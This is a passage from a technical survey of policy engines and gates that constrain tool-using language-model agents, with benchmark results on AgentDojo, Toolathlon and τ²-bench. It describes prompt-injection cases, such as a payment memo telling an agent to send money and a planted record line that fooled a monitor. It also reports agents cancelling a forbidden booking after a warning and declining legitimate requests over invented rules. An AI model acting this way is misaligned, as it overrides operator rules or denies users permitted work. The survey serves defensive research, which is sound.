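A language model writes this policy from the user's request and the tool documentation, before the agent has read anything. Sapien then compiles the expression into a kind of state machine. Suppose the list contains $40 that Dana sent three days ago and $900 that Lee sent three weeks ago, with a memo telling the agent to return the money at once. The engine would handle the following calls in this way:

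| Proposed call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| send_money to Dana, $40 | Refused | The agent has not listed the transactions yet |
| list_transactions | Allowed | This is the expected step, and the engine stores the result as tx |
| send_money to Lee, $900 | Refused | Lee did not send the only payment of the last week |
| send_money to Dana, $40 | Allowed | Recipient and amount both match the stored record |
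| send_money to Dana, $40 again | Refused | The policy permits only one payment |

After a refusal, the agent receives the name of the argument that failed and the source code of the predicate, so it can correct the call. The memo cannot change the policy, even if it misleads the agent.

Each predicate checks a single argument. If the predicates accepted any sender and any amount from the past week, and one person had paid $500 and another $1, a hijacked agent could send $500 to the person who had paid $1. The policy prevents this by requiring exactly one incoming payment in that week. If two people sent money, it refuses both refunds, which is reasonable because the request was ambiguous.

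When a task has several subtasks, the engine may be unable to determine which one a call belongs to. Suppose a user wants to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, and each subtask starts with an email search. After the first search, Sapien tracks both possibilities, each with its own stored variables, and drops one when a later call fits only the other. The policy can also contain a gap for instructions the user has delegated to a document, such as a to-do list. Sapien fills the gap with a new sub-policy once the agent has fetched the list. If an attacker can edit the list, the sub-policy will reflect what the attacker wants.

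All rules about history depend on the quality of the records. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded AgentDojo runs through a monitor with five general rules, including one that required approval before a payment. The monitor flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the payment rule flagged every payment. Kekatos and colleagues also tested a naive rule about where a payee's details came from. An attacker could defeat it by planting a single line in the record in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each value to the lookup that produced it prevented this attack. The refund policy above does the same by reading the sender field and ignoring the memo.

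### A test with a fully hijacked agent

Ordinary attack tests measure the model's resistance and the policy's strength together, because an attack fails if either the model resists it or the policy blocks it. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed the attacker already controls the agent completely. For each attack, they asked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They trusted only the model that writes the initial policy and the process that fills gaps in it from sources the attacker could not tamper with. If part of a policy relied on a language model's judgement, they assumed the attacker could fool that model.

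To decide each case, they first checked whether the policy blocked a tool that the attack required. On AgentDojo, they also replayed the benchmark's own attack sequence. Then another language model, which could see the policy, searched for an attack the policy would allow, and people decided the remaining cases. The search could have missed a successful attack, so the defence rates may be slightly too high.

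| Share of attacks ruled out | List of allowed tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32% | 65% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks, four models | 23–35% | 62–85% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks and over 600 tools. Tiffany and colleagues wrote its attacks themselves and aimed them at tools that the user's task needs, so a simple list of allowed tools blocks few of them. The list does so well on AgentDojo because the attacks there often need a tool that the task doesn't. The top figure, 85% for Claude Opus 5, is 34 of 40 attacks.

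Most of the remaining attacks worked through the content of a permitted action, such as the text of a summary the user had asked for. On AgentDojo, more than a third of the successful attacks had the same goal, getting the agent to write a particular sentence in its final answer, which requires no tool call.

Depending on the model, Sapien's agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without a policy. Some policies were too literal. One required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, although the database listed it as "London Luxury". Sapien's main drawback is the added time. Writing a policy took 43 to 100 seconds on AgentDojo, longer than many of the tasks took. On Toolathlon, the average task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without.

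### Permissions that expire

An agent usually holds the same credentials for a whole session, so an attacker who redirects it can use all of them. Capability-based systems instead attach permission to a token for a specific action. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies this idea to tool calls. In its banking example, a token for sending money is valid for 30 seconds and a single payment, and the agent can get one only after checking the balance. A second component verifies the token's signature and expiry and checks that it matches the call. If an agent delegates work to another agent, it can pass on a token with less time or fewer uses, but never more.

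A short-lived token doesn't stop an attacker from changing the recipient of a legitimate payment. AgentCap therefore records where important arguments come from and refuses a recipient that appears only in untrusted text. In the refund case, the operator would have to mark the sender field of a transaction as trusted and the memo as untrusted. AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score that falls after every refusal. With the default settings, three refusals in a row cut the agent off. This limits an attacker's attempts, but it also cuts off an honest agent after three wrongful refusals in a row.

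Three of these engines have AgentDojo results with GPT-4o:

| System | Attack success without → with | Tasks completed without attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 39.9% → 1.0% | little change reported |
| FORGE, less strict policy | 25.2% → 1.7% | 79.0% → 57.3% |
| AgentCap | 45.6% → 5.1% | 81% → 78% |

The unprotected agents already differ by 20 points in attack success, so the setups cannot have been the same and the rows are not a ranking. The FORGE row leaves out the extra defence that repeats the user's request. Results for a single system can vary too. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent themselves, it completed only 68% of attack-free tasks, because its generated policies often blocked arguments that the policy writer had not anticipated. With the newer GPT-5.4, AgentCap reduced attack success from 33.2% to zero but lowered task completion by seven points.

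### Fixed policies and policies for each task

Progent and Sapien generate a policy for each request because a personal assistant has no fixed job. Paying a bill is appropriate if the user asked for it, but unauthorized if they only asked for a summary of their inbox. FORGE, AgentCap and Agent-C need rules that someone has set beforehand. Palumbo and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that nobody can guarantee that a generated policy captures what the user wants.

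The airline has a stronger reason to prefer fixed rules. Progent and Sapien assume that the user is honest and entitled to whatever they ask for. A policy generated from the message "move my basic economy flight to Friday" would permit the call that the airline forbids. A customer's request should only narrow what the airline allows the agent to do in that conversation. Progent supports this by evaluating general policies first, and no task policy can override their prohibitions. The airline could write its own rules once as general policies and use a generated policy as a second filter, for example to stop an agent from cancelling a booking when the customer only asked about baggage.

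### Rules or a second model as judge

Some conditions are hard to check in code. If a user asks an agent to email Alice a summary of their notes, a predicate can check the address but not whether the summary is faithful. For such checks, a Sapien policy can call an LLM judge, a second language model that answers yes or no. The judge sees only the notes and the proposed email. Its answer can only add a restriction, so an attacker who fools it still can't change the recipient or send a second message.

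Using a judge for the entire policy is riskier. Kamath and colleagues tested DynaGuard, a language model trained to enforce written rules, on open-weight agents. Compliance averaged 74% with DynaGuard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. In one conversation, DynaGuard let the agent disclose an order to an unverified customer.

Language model judges do much better when other software has already established the facts. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, gave the same structured facts about tools and tasks to a set of logic rules, a scoring formula and a language model. All three decided all 20 test scenarios correctly. With so few cases, the test could easily miss a moderate difference, but it suggests that the hard part is often establishing what a call would do, and that almost any competent method can then apply the policy. The remaining reasons to use rules are that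 they give the same answer every time, that persuasive text in a document cannot change how they are applied, and that they are fast. Sapien's deterministic checks took less than a millisecond per step, while its judges added between 1.4 and 3.5 seconds to an average AgentDojo task.

### What refusing cannot achieve

A monitor that can only refuse calls can enforce safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. Palumbo and colleagues trace this to earlier work on security automata, which characterised the safety properties a monitor can enforce by watching a program run. Every violation of a safety property first occurs at a specific moment. For the rule "no refund goes to a stranger's card", that moment is the refund call, which the monitor can refuse.

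"The customer eventually gets the refund" is a liveness property, meaning that something good must happen at some point. No single call violates it, because the agent could still issue the refund on its next turn as long as the conversation continues. If the agent never does, there is no call to refuse. A deadline makes the violation detectable, but a monitor that can only refuse calls still can't prevent it, because the deadline can pass without a call. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge this limit in Sapien, where an injected instruction that persuades the agent to give up produces no forbidden call, so the engine does not intervene.

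Some software has to act on its own to make a required action happen. AgentSpec can do this to a limited extent because its rules can run predefined actions, including when the agent declares itself finished. In a worksheet, the program itself submits the form once the fields are filled. An airline that owes refunds for cancelled flights would do better to issue them with ordinary code than to rely on an agent and a policy engine, because the engine can ensure that a refund goes to the right card but not that it is sent.

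## How much more reliable do enforced rules make an agent?

A policy engine that refuses a forbidden call prevents one mistake, but the agent may still fail the customer afterwards. Only experiments can show whether agents with enforced rules complete more tasks, and many compare whole systems that differ in their prompts, memory and checks at once. Two studies from 2026 isolate enforcement better. Reddy and colleagues ran the same agent with and without gates. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, by Zhang, Kweon and Han, kept the task and the model fixed and varied whether the agent saw the state of its task, received instructions based on it, or faced a gate that enforced it.

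### Four gates in front of the airline's tools

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates by hand for the airline domain of τ²-bench. One blocks cancellations that break the rules on fares, timing, insurance and flights already taken. Another blocks wrong baggage charges and the removal of bags, a third blocks any change to the number of passengers, and the fourth blocks writes to records that the agent has not read in the current session. If a gate crashes, the call goes through. The benchmark's scorer replays the agent's calls on a fresh database, so refused calls had to be removed from the record first, or the scorer would have executed them.

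With gpt-4o-mini as the agent and five runs of each of the 50 tasks, the gates raised the number of successful runs from 74 to 105 out of 250, or from 29.6% to 42.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is wide, from 4 to 21 percentage points, because there are only 50 tasks. A second experiment with 15 new runs per task found almost the same gain, 12.3 points, so lucky runs are an unlikely explanation. But that experiment used the same tasks, and a test on tasks that played no part in developing the gates would be more convincing.

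The gates improved consistency more than average success. The table shows pass^k for k from 1 to 5:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without gates | 29.6% | 16.8% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| With four gates | 42.0% | 33.2% | 29.4% | 27.2% | 26.0% |

With five runs per task, pass^5 is the share of tasks that succeeded in all five. The number of such tasks rose from 4 to 13. OpenRouter gives an example of the inconsistency behind the low figure. In one run, gpt-4o-mini cancelled an uninsured basic economy booking that was more than a day old, which the policy forbids, and promised a refund of $208. In another run, it refused the same cancellation. A deterministic gate refuses it every time. Yu and colleagues lost some of this advantage when they replaced their gate with a language model verifier that runs on local hardware, and pass^5 was 16 points lower.

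### Where the gain comes from

A gate can change the outcome of a run only if it refuses something. Reddy and colleagues therefore separated the tasks in which a gate fired at least once from those in which none did. They also ran the experiment with a stronger model, gpt-5.2.

| | Tasks | Success without gates | Success with gates | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, a gate fired | 26 | 13.8% | 33.1% | +19.2 |
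| gpt-4o-mini, no gate fired | 24 | 46.7% | 51.7% | +5.0 |
| gpt-5.2, a gate fired | 18 | 33.3% | 66.7% | +33.3 |
| gpt-5.2, no gate fired | 32 | 76.9% | 74.4% | −2.5 |

If $p$ is the share of tasks in which a gate fired, the overall gain is

$$\Delta = p\,\Delta_{\text{fired}} + (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{not fired}}$$

The second term should be zero apart from chance, so Reddy and colleagues approximate the gain as $p\,\Delta_{\text{fired}}$, the share of tasks where a gate fired times the effect on those tasks. For gpt-4o-mini this is 0.52 × 19.2 = 10.0 of the 12.4 points. The remaining 2.4 come from tasks in which the gates did nothing, and the confidence interval for the effect on those tasks includes zero. Because the gain depends on how often gates fire, a gain on hand-picked tasks is a poor guide to the gain on the whole benchmark. The same gates added 30 points on eight tasks chosen because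 they provoke this kind of failure.

For GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. This result comes from a single experiment with five runs per task, and the confidence interval for the gain starts at 0.4 points, so it is weak evidence on its own. But FORGE, the policy engine of Palumbo and colleagues, also helped GPT-5.2 on the airline tasks. Two independent sets of rules improved the same model in the same domain, which is fairly good evidence that the effect is real.

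The stronger model broke the rules less often, with refusals in 43 of 250 runs compared with 83 for gpt-4o-mini. Yet on the tasks where gates fired, it gained 30 successful runs and gpt-4o-mini gained only 25, or roughly 0.7 extra successes per run with a refusal, against 0.3. This is probably because a stronger model is better at finding a permitted solution after its first attempt is refused. So the benefit of a gate does not fall in proportion to violations, at least at first.

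### How often the gates were right

To audit the gates, Reddy and colleagues compared every refused call with the benchmark's reference solution. A refusal counted as correct if the reference solution did not include the call. The audit added a fifth gate, for basic economy, to the four in the main experiment. The last column shows how many points success changed when they removed one of the five gates.

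| Gate | Refusals | Correct | Precision | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, although the same people wrote it from the same policy as the cancellation gate, which made no errors. A deterministic rule can be wrong, and if it is, it makes the same mistake every time. A mistaken refusal by the read-before-write gate is probably less harmful, because the agent can read the record and repeat the call.

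Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate accounts for almost the whole gain. That is plausible given how often it fired, but the last column supports it only weakly. Removing this gate reduced the gain of about twelve points by two, and removing the flawless passenger gate apparently improved the result. Changes this small are probably mostly noise.

The cancellation gate worked most clearly in task 48, where the customer lies about the timing to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across several configurations of gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1, agents with gates passed all 16 runs, while agents without them passed at most one of 16. The gate took the facts from the database, so the lie had no effect. Reddy and colleagues argue that firmer prompting could not fix such cases because the model has the right rule but the wrong facts. They did not test stronger prompts, though,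 and an instruction to check every date against the booking record might help.

Two further tests covered settings where gates should not help. The retail tools in τ²-bench already enforce many of their own preconditions, and adding a set of gates changed the number of successful runs from 40 to 37 out of 64. The difference could be chance, but a bug that blocked corrected calls explains much of it. In the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use in which bad calls usually produce an error, a gate never fired in 200 conversations. Success still fell from 52.5% to 51.0%, which gives an idea of how much scores vary between identical runs.

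These experiments don't show why the gates help. When a gate refuses a call, it also returns an error message with the reason, and the agent might do just as well with that information alone.

### Showing the state, giving an instruction, or enforcing it

Zhang and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these effects. A simulated user gives the agent a procurement plan with steps such as requesting quotes, choosing a vendor and placing the order. Some steps have prerequisites. Over 44 messages, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and changes what another depends on. The agent must carry out each step once, when the user asks for it and its prerequisites are complete, and any mistake fails the episode. The traps include requests for steps that are not ready, new requests for finished steps, and one genuine order to redo a step.

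The agent worked under four conditions:

- Transcript: the agent has only the plan and the conversation.
- Checklist: each message also shows the exact status of every step.
- Instruction: software works out which step the user means and tells the agent what to do, for example that the step is already done and must not be repeated.
- Enforcement: the agent gets the same instruction, and a gate refuses any action that the recorded state forbids.

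In the last two conditions, the agent's own model turns the plan into a state machine at the start. A step counts as done only if there is a receipt for it, so the agent cannot just claim to have done it. The table shows the share of 128 episodes that had no mistakes. The plans with 15 steps also have more prerequisites per step.

| | Transcript | Checklist | Instruction | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
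| Qwen3-235B, 10 steps | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-235B, 15 steps | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, 10 steps | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, 15 steps | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 10 steps | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 15 steps | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The checklist had surprisingly little effect, given that it was always accurate. In one episode, the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate when the user mentioned it again with a new order number. The agent replied that the checklist marked the step as done, then ordered the certificate again. Zhang and colleagues replayed such moments from the transcript condition. In 42 of 52 repeated orders by Qwen3-235B, the reply never mentioned that the step was finished. The model confirmed that the prerequisites were complete and went ahead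 without checking whether the step was still needed.

The 0.98 score for enforcement measures whether the recorded state is correct, as Zhang and colleagues point out. It is almost no evidence of the agent's ability, because a trivial program that carries out every request without remembering anything would score 0.99 behind the same gate. The gate stops all the wrong actions, and the test requires little else.

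The gap between instruction and enforcement also depends on the scoring. Sometimes the agent declined a request but quoted the code that places an order, and the strict scoring counted this as an order. With more lenient scoring, Qwen3-235B's results on 10 steps were 0.50, 0.79, 0.90 and 0.98, and the difference between the last two was no longer statistically significant.

Success with enforcement also depended on the agent following its instructions. When Zhang and colleagues moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, Qwen3-235B's success with enforcement fell from 0.98 to 0.66 on 10 steps, and the smaller model's fell from 0.97 to 0.26 on 15 steps. The gate still blocked forbidden actions, but the agents followed the instructions less often, and a gate can't carry out steps the agent skips.

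### Reasoning models and wrong records

Letting Qwen3-235B reason before each reply raised its score with the plain transcript from 0.38 to 0.80 on 10 steps. Scores with enforcement did not rise, so enforcement lost most of its advantage over the plain transcript, and its scores were no longer distinguishable from those with instruction. With reasoning, the gate had little to refuse, and nearly all the remaining errors were steps the agent failed to carry out. In some of these, the model declined a legitimate request because of a rule it had made up, most often that the project had been terminated.

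A gate can also go wrong when its records do. Zhang and colleagues corrupted the state deliberately, by marking steps as done or not done at random and deleting prerequisites:

| Average corruptions per episode | Success with enforcement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 1.9 | 0.41 |
| 6.5 | 0.06 |

The plans in this test did not say that each step should happen only once, and an agent with only the transcript scored 0.34 on them. With about two errors per episode, enforcement was therefore only slightly better than the transcript alone. In episodes with exactly one corruption, wrongly marking a step as done caused failure in all 12 cases, usually because the agent skipped the step, while deleting a prerequisite caused no failures in 16 cases. At the two lower corruption rates, rebuilding the state from the log of receipts would have restored the right decision in 146 of 148 affected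 cases. For the airline, this is a reason to have the gate look up the booking at each call rather than rely on a copy made earlier in the conversation.

### The same comparison on the airline tasks

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the comparison on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, using 16 rules that a model had derived from the policy. Qwen3-235B played both the agent and the customer, with two runs per task. The agent always had the full policy in its prompt.

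| Condition | Success | Executed calls that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 0.39 | 26 |
| Relevant facts and rules shown with each record | 0.52 | 4 |
| One warning, after which a repeated call goes through | 0.49 | 8 |
| Enforcement | 0.54 | 0 |

Enforcement raised success by 15 points, with a confidence interval from 4 to 26. But showing the agent which rules applied to the booking raised it nearly as much, and the experiment is too small to distinguish between the success rates in the three lower rows. This suggests that much of the effect Reddy and colleagues measured may come from giving the agent information at the right moment. However, only enforcement eliminated the violations. In the warning condition, one customer claimed that another employee had promised a cancellation. The agent acknowledged that the system had flagged the booking as ineligible and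 cancelled it anyway "as a goodwill gesture".

The smaller Qwen3.6-35B, with four runs per task, hardly benefited. Its success rate rose from 0.730 to 0.755, a difference well within chance, and its pass^4 fell from 0.56 to 0.52. Without a gate, only 3.5% of its conversations included an attempt that the rules would have caught, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. Most of its wrong changes were permitted calls with wrong details, such as the wrong flight, which eligibility rules cannot detect.

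### A test where enforcement lowered the score

PM-Bench simulates a week in which the agent must remember to do things at the right time. At each of 80 steps, the agent reads a short description of what is happening and selects any task that has become due, for example because a certain person appears or it is three o'clock. The difficulty is recognising when a task is due. Scores are a form of F1, which penalises both missed tasks and false alarms.

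| | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Checklist | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Instruction | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate that enforces a model's judgement of what is due | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gate that enforces only the recorded status | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Here the checklist did at least as well as everything else. The instruction condition and the stricter gate relied on a separate call to the same model to decide which tasks were due. For Qwen3.6-35B, that call recognised only 37% of the due tasks. The gate then refused about 22 selections per run, and 17 of those selections were correct. A gate that relies on an unreliable judgement enforces its mistakes. A gate that only blocked tasks already completed or cancelled did less damage, but it had almost nothing useful to block.

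### When enforcement pays

The results of both studies fit a simple balance of successes gained and lost. Assume that a forbidden action fails the task if it goes through, as it does in a benchmark that scores the final database. Then

$$\text{gain} \approx a \cdot d \cdot u \cdot r \;-\; w \cdot l$$

Here $a$ is the share of conversations in which the agent attempts a forbidden action, $d$ is the fraction of those attempts that software can recognise from recorded facts, and $u$ is the fraction of the recognisable attempts that the tool itself would let through. $r$ is the fraction of refusals after which the agent then completes the task. $w$ is the share of conversations in which the gate refuses a call that the task needs, and $l$ is the fraction of those conversations that fail as a result.

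Enforcement therefore produces a gain only if four conditions hold. First, violations must be frequent, because otherwise $a$ is small. Qwen3.6-35B's violations on the airline tasks were too rare. Even a perfect recovery after every refusal would have gained only 3.5 points, too little for the experiment to detect. Second, the recorded state must be enough to decide whether the rule is broken, which was not the case on PM-Bench. Third, the tool must not already block the call, as the retail tools often do. Fourth, the rule must be correct, because each mistaken refusal adds to $w$. Most of the baggage gate's refusals were mistaken.

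For Qwen3-235B on the airline tasks, the product $a \cdot d \cdot u$ was 0.24 and the gain was 0.15. Mistaken refusals were probably negligible, since the gate would have allowed all 49 changes in the reference solutions. If so, the agent recovered after roughly 60% of the gate's refusals.

Evidence that enforced rules improve task success comes from very few sources. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark that meets these conditions and found none. The closest was WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks with permissive tools, but its users are cooperative, and only one of five rules fired. An airline may see more attempts to break rules than WorkBench does, because real customers have reasons to push for exceptions. It will probably see fewer than τ²-bench, which includes many tasks designed to tempt the agent, because it will also handle many routine requests to which no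 rule applies.

### Do better models remove the need for gates?

In the procurement test, one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning, succeeded in all 32 episodes without enforced rules, using only the transcript, when the plan stated that each step should happen once. Without that sentence, it succeeded in 16 of 32. A clear instruction was enough for a strong reasoning model on this task, although its true success rate could still be about 90%, given only 32 episodes.

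The airline results are less encouraging. On December 3, 2026, OpenRouter listed GPT-5.1 first with 80.0%, and 39 of the 141 entries were within five points of it. Scores often vary by two or three points between runs of the same model, so the order at the top means little. Progress over time is also difficult to judge, because the best agents on Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, which reached 56% with models from 2025, were tested on the original tasks, many of which had faults.

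It isn't clear how many of the remaining failures a gate could prevent, because OpenRouter's scorer also fails an agent that handles the booking correctly but reports a wrong total. It even fails an agent that says "$23,552.50" where the answer key has 23553. OpenRouter does not publish pass^k, which would at least show how many of the failures are inconsistent.

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, reports pass^4 for a newer and harder domain. In Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, the agent works for a bank whose rules and procedures are spread over 698 documents, and a task requires information from an average of about 19. The best model in March 2026, GPT-5.2, had a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. If every task had the same 37.4% chance of success, pass^4 would be only 2%, so the model must handle some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. Artificial Analysis'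 *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent test in the same domain, doesn't report pass^k, but its averages are higher and apparently newer, led by Qwen3.8 Max with 51.3%, Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%.

No published study seems to have tested deterministic gates with these three models on the banking tasks. Gates would probably raise their scores less than on the airline tasks, because much of the difficulty is finding the right documents and combining what they require. But a gate might catch one kind of failure that Sierra describes, in which a model completes the expected actions and then takes another without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer wanted a new card.

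*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) gives more direct evidence that recent models still break written rules. When Claude Sonnet 5 had the policy in its prompt and faced requests that would lead to a violation, it made forbidden calls in 14.8% of conversations on one set of tests and 13.2% on another. It also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. Without the policy, it made forbidden calls more than 98% of the time, so the prompt prevented most violations, but a substantial share remained. The conversations were built to provoke violations, so the rate in ordinary customer service will be much lower.

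A model's size is a poor guide to whether it needs a gate. In the airline comparison, the rules would have fired in 3% of conversations with the small Qwen3.5-9B, 3.5% with Qwen3.6-35B, and 24% with both gpt-4.1-mini and the much larger Qwen3-235B. Before enforcing any rules, an operator can run them over recorded conversations and count how often they would have fired. Zhang and colleagues did this for the smallest model and skipped the gated experiment because the count was so low.

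As a model improves, it attempts fewer violations, so a larger share of the gate's refusals are mistaken. Suppose a model attempts a catchable violation in 3.5% of conversations and recovers from 60% of refusals. Correct refusals then add 2.1 points to the success rate, and the gate lowers overall success if mistaken refusals ruin more than 2.1% of conversations. Mistaken refusals may already have hurt gpt-5.2, which did worse with gates on three of the tasks where they fired. An operator may still want the gate, since a wrongful cancellation counts the same as any other failed task in average success. With Qwen3.6-35B, the gate made no measurable difference to success, but the number of calls that broke a rule fell from seven in 200 conversations to zero.

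## Can a written company policy be turned into enforceable rules automatically?

Companies write their policies in prose for employees to read, but a gate needs predicates, so somebody has to translate the policy. Reddy and colleagues wrote their airline gates by hand, and 40 of the baggage gate's 42 refusals were wrong. An engineer who translates every clause by hand becomes the new bottleneck and has to start again whenever the policy changes.

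A language model can draft the rules much faster than a person can, but someone still has to check whether each rule can work at all and whether it means the same thing as the policy clause it came from. Some drafted rules would block a tool forever, whatever the customer does. Software can catch many of the unworkable rules without understanding the policy, but nobody has found an equally easy way to check that a rule matches its clause.

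### The four passes of NOMOS

NOMOS, the system by Yu and colleagues, translates a policy once, before deployment, so that no language model runs while the gate decides about a call. It works in four passes:

1. Ordinary code splits the document into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. A language model turns the clauses into candidate rules. It does this five times, and a later vote drops the candidates that only a minority of the runs produced.
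3. Ordinary code checks every candidate against the tool schemas, then repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. Ordinary code writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

In the second pass, the model picks a condition from a fixed list, names the tools to guard, and can only write rules of the form "block when this condition holds". The fixed list eliminated an error in an earlier version, where the model wrote rules freely and some came out inverted, blocking what the policy allowed.

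The list also makes NOMOS less automatic than it sounds. A person writes the code behind each condition (34 of them for the three τ²-bench domains), along with two tables that record which tools can clear a condition and which arguments it reads. For example, the airline's cancellation clause has four alternative grounds, including a booking less than 24 hours old and insurance that covers the reason. A single hand-written predicate, cancellation_ineligible, covers all four, so the model only has to match the clause to that name and attach it to the cancellation tool. An airline with an unusual rule would first need an engineer to write a new predicate.

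### "Authenticate the user first"

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. The model turned this clause into a rule that blocks every tool until the customer is authenticated. That includes find_user_id_by_email and find_user_id_by_name_zip, the two tools the agent uses to authenticate customers, so no conversation could get past its first step. A new employee would infer that these tools are exempt, but a gate applies the rule as written.

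NOMOS can repair the rule without any notion of what authentication is. If $T$ is the set of tools that the rule guards and $E$ is the set of tools that can clear its condition, the repaired rule guards

$$T' = T \setminus E$$

Here $E$ contains the two lookup tools, so the rule no longer covers them but still covers ten others. NOMOS rejects a rule if the domain has none of the tools that could clear its condition, because the rule would block forever. It rejected an authentication rule for the airline, which has no authentication tool.

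The other checks also compare names. Some candidate airline rules required the customer's confirmation for read-only tools, so the agent would have had to get a "yes" before looking up a flight's status. NOMOS restricts such rules to tools that change data. It also detaches a rule from any tool that lacks the argument the rule reads.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from five extractions | 79 | 53 |
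| Repaired: blocked the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Repaired: required confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| Read an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| Rejected: no tool could ever satisfy it | 5 | 0 |
| Rejected: covered all tools and could not be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Rejected: too few extractions agreed | 3 | 1 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Rules enforced | 10 | 5 |

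The drop from 79 candidates to 10 rules overstates the losses, because five extractions of one document mostly repeat each other. The share of candidates with a structural fault is more informative, at 37% for the airline and 13% for retail. When Yu and colleagues compiled a separate pool of candidates with all the checks switched off, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function.

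The problem persisted when Yu and colleagues used a more capable frontier model for the extraction. It produced an authentication rule that would have refused every call the airline's agent made. The checks caught this rule too, but they examine one rule at a time, so they would miss two rules that each block the tool the other needs.

### Replaying the rules over old conversations

NOMOS also compiled the telecom policy clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a rule that prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed every structural check because the tool existed, the arguments matched and other tools could clear the condition.

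NOMOS found the problem with the telecom rule by replaying recorded conversations of an agent that ran without a gate. It keeps the conversations that the benchmark scored as successful and counts how many of their calls each rule would have refused. The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, but none of the 44 calls to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, which the same condition also guarded. The right repair is therefore to remove the rule from the payment request tool and keep it on the tool that restores the line.

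The replay needs no language model, but it flags a rule only if the rule refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls. It flagged nothing in the airline and retail domains, and so missed the basic economy rule that wrongly refuses cabin upgrades. It also cannot detect a rule that is too weak, because such a rule refuses too few calls. The one error it caught was in telecom, the domain Yu and colleagues used to develop it, so that result is more an illustration than evidence of how often the replay works.

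### Fewer violations on airline and retail tasks

To measure violations, Yu and colleagues checked the recorded conversations against a separate set of hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail. The table shows the share of state-changing calls that broke at least one of these rules when the agent was the small open model gemma-4-26B.

| | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) |
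| Retail | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |

Many of the violations without a gate occurred when the agent made a second change after only one "yes". If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the gate still lowers the airline violation rate from 36.8% to 2.6% and the retail rate from 13.6% to 5.3%.

The airline agent also made only a third as many changes with the gate. Its pass^4 still rose from 21.2% to 34.4%, although the agent can pass some of these tasks by changing nothing. Retail success barely changed. The compiled airline rules did at least as well as the 16 hand-written ones, averaging 47.6% success compared with 42.8%. This is the best evidence so far that automatic translation can match an engineer's rules, though it comes from one domain with 50 tasks, and an engineer wrote the predicates for both sets of rules.

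Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules, one about where refunds may go and one about exchanging an item for itself. The hand-written checker had missed these cases too. Yu and colleagues found them by having a second model audit a sample of the checker's verdicts, and correcting the checker raised the measured retail violation rate from 3.3% to 6.9%. Without such an audit, an operator would have no sign that the clauses were missing. NOMOS extracted candidates from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 retail sections. Some of the other sections may contain nothing a gate could enforce, but the compiler does not establish that.

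The checker makes the same mistake as the compiled basic economy rule, so 10 of the 234 airline violations were attempts to change only the cabin. This barely affects the totals, but it shows that two supposedly independent readings of a short sentence can be wrong in the same way.

All three authors work at Corners Co., which is not releasing the compiler, its extraction prompt or the code behind the predicates. They have published the enforced rules, the checker and the compilation reports, so outsiders can inspect the rules but cannot regenerate them or test the compiler on another policy.

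### The cost of blocking prompt injection

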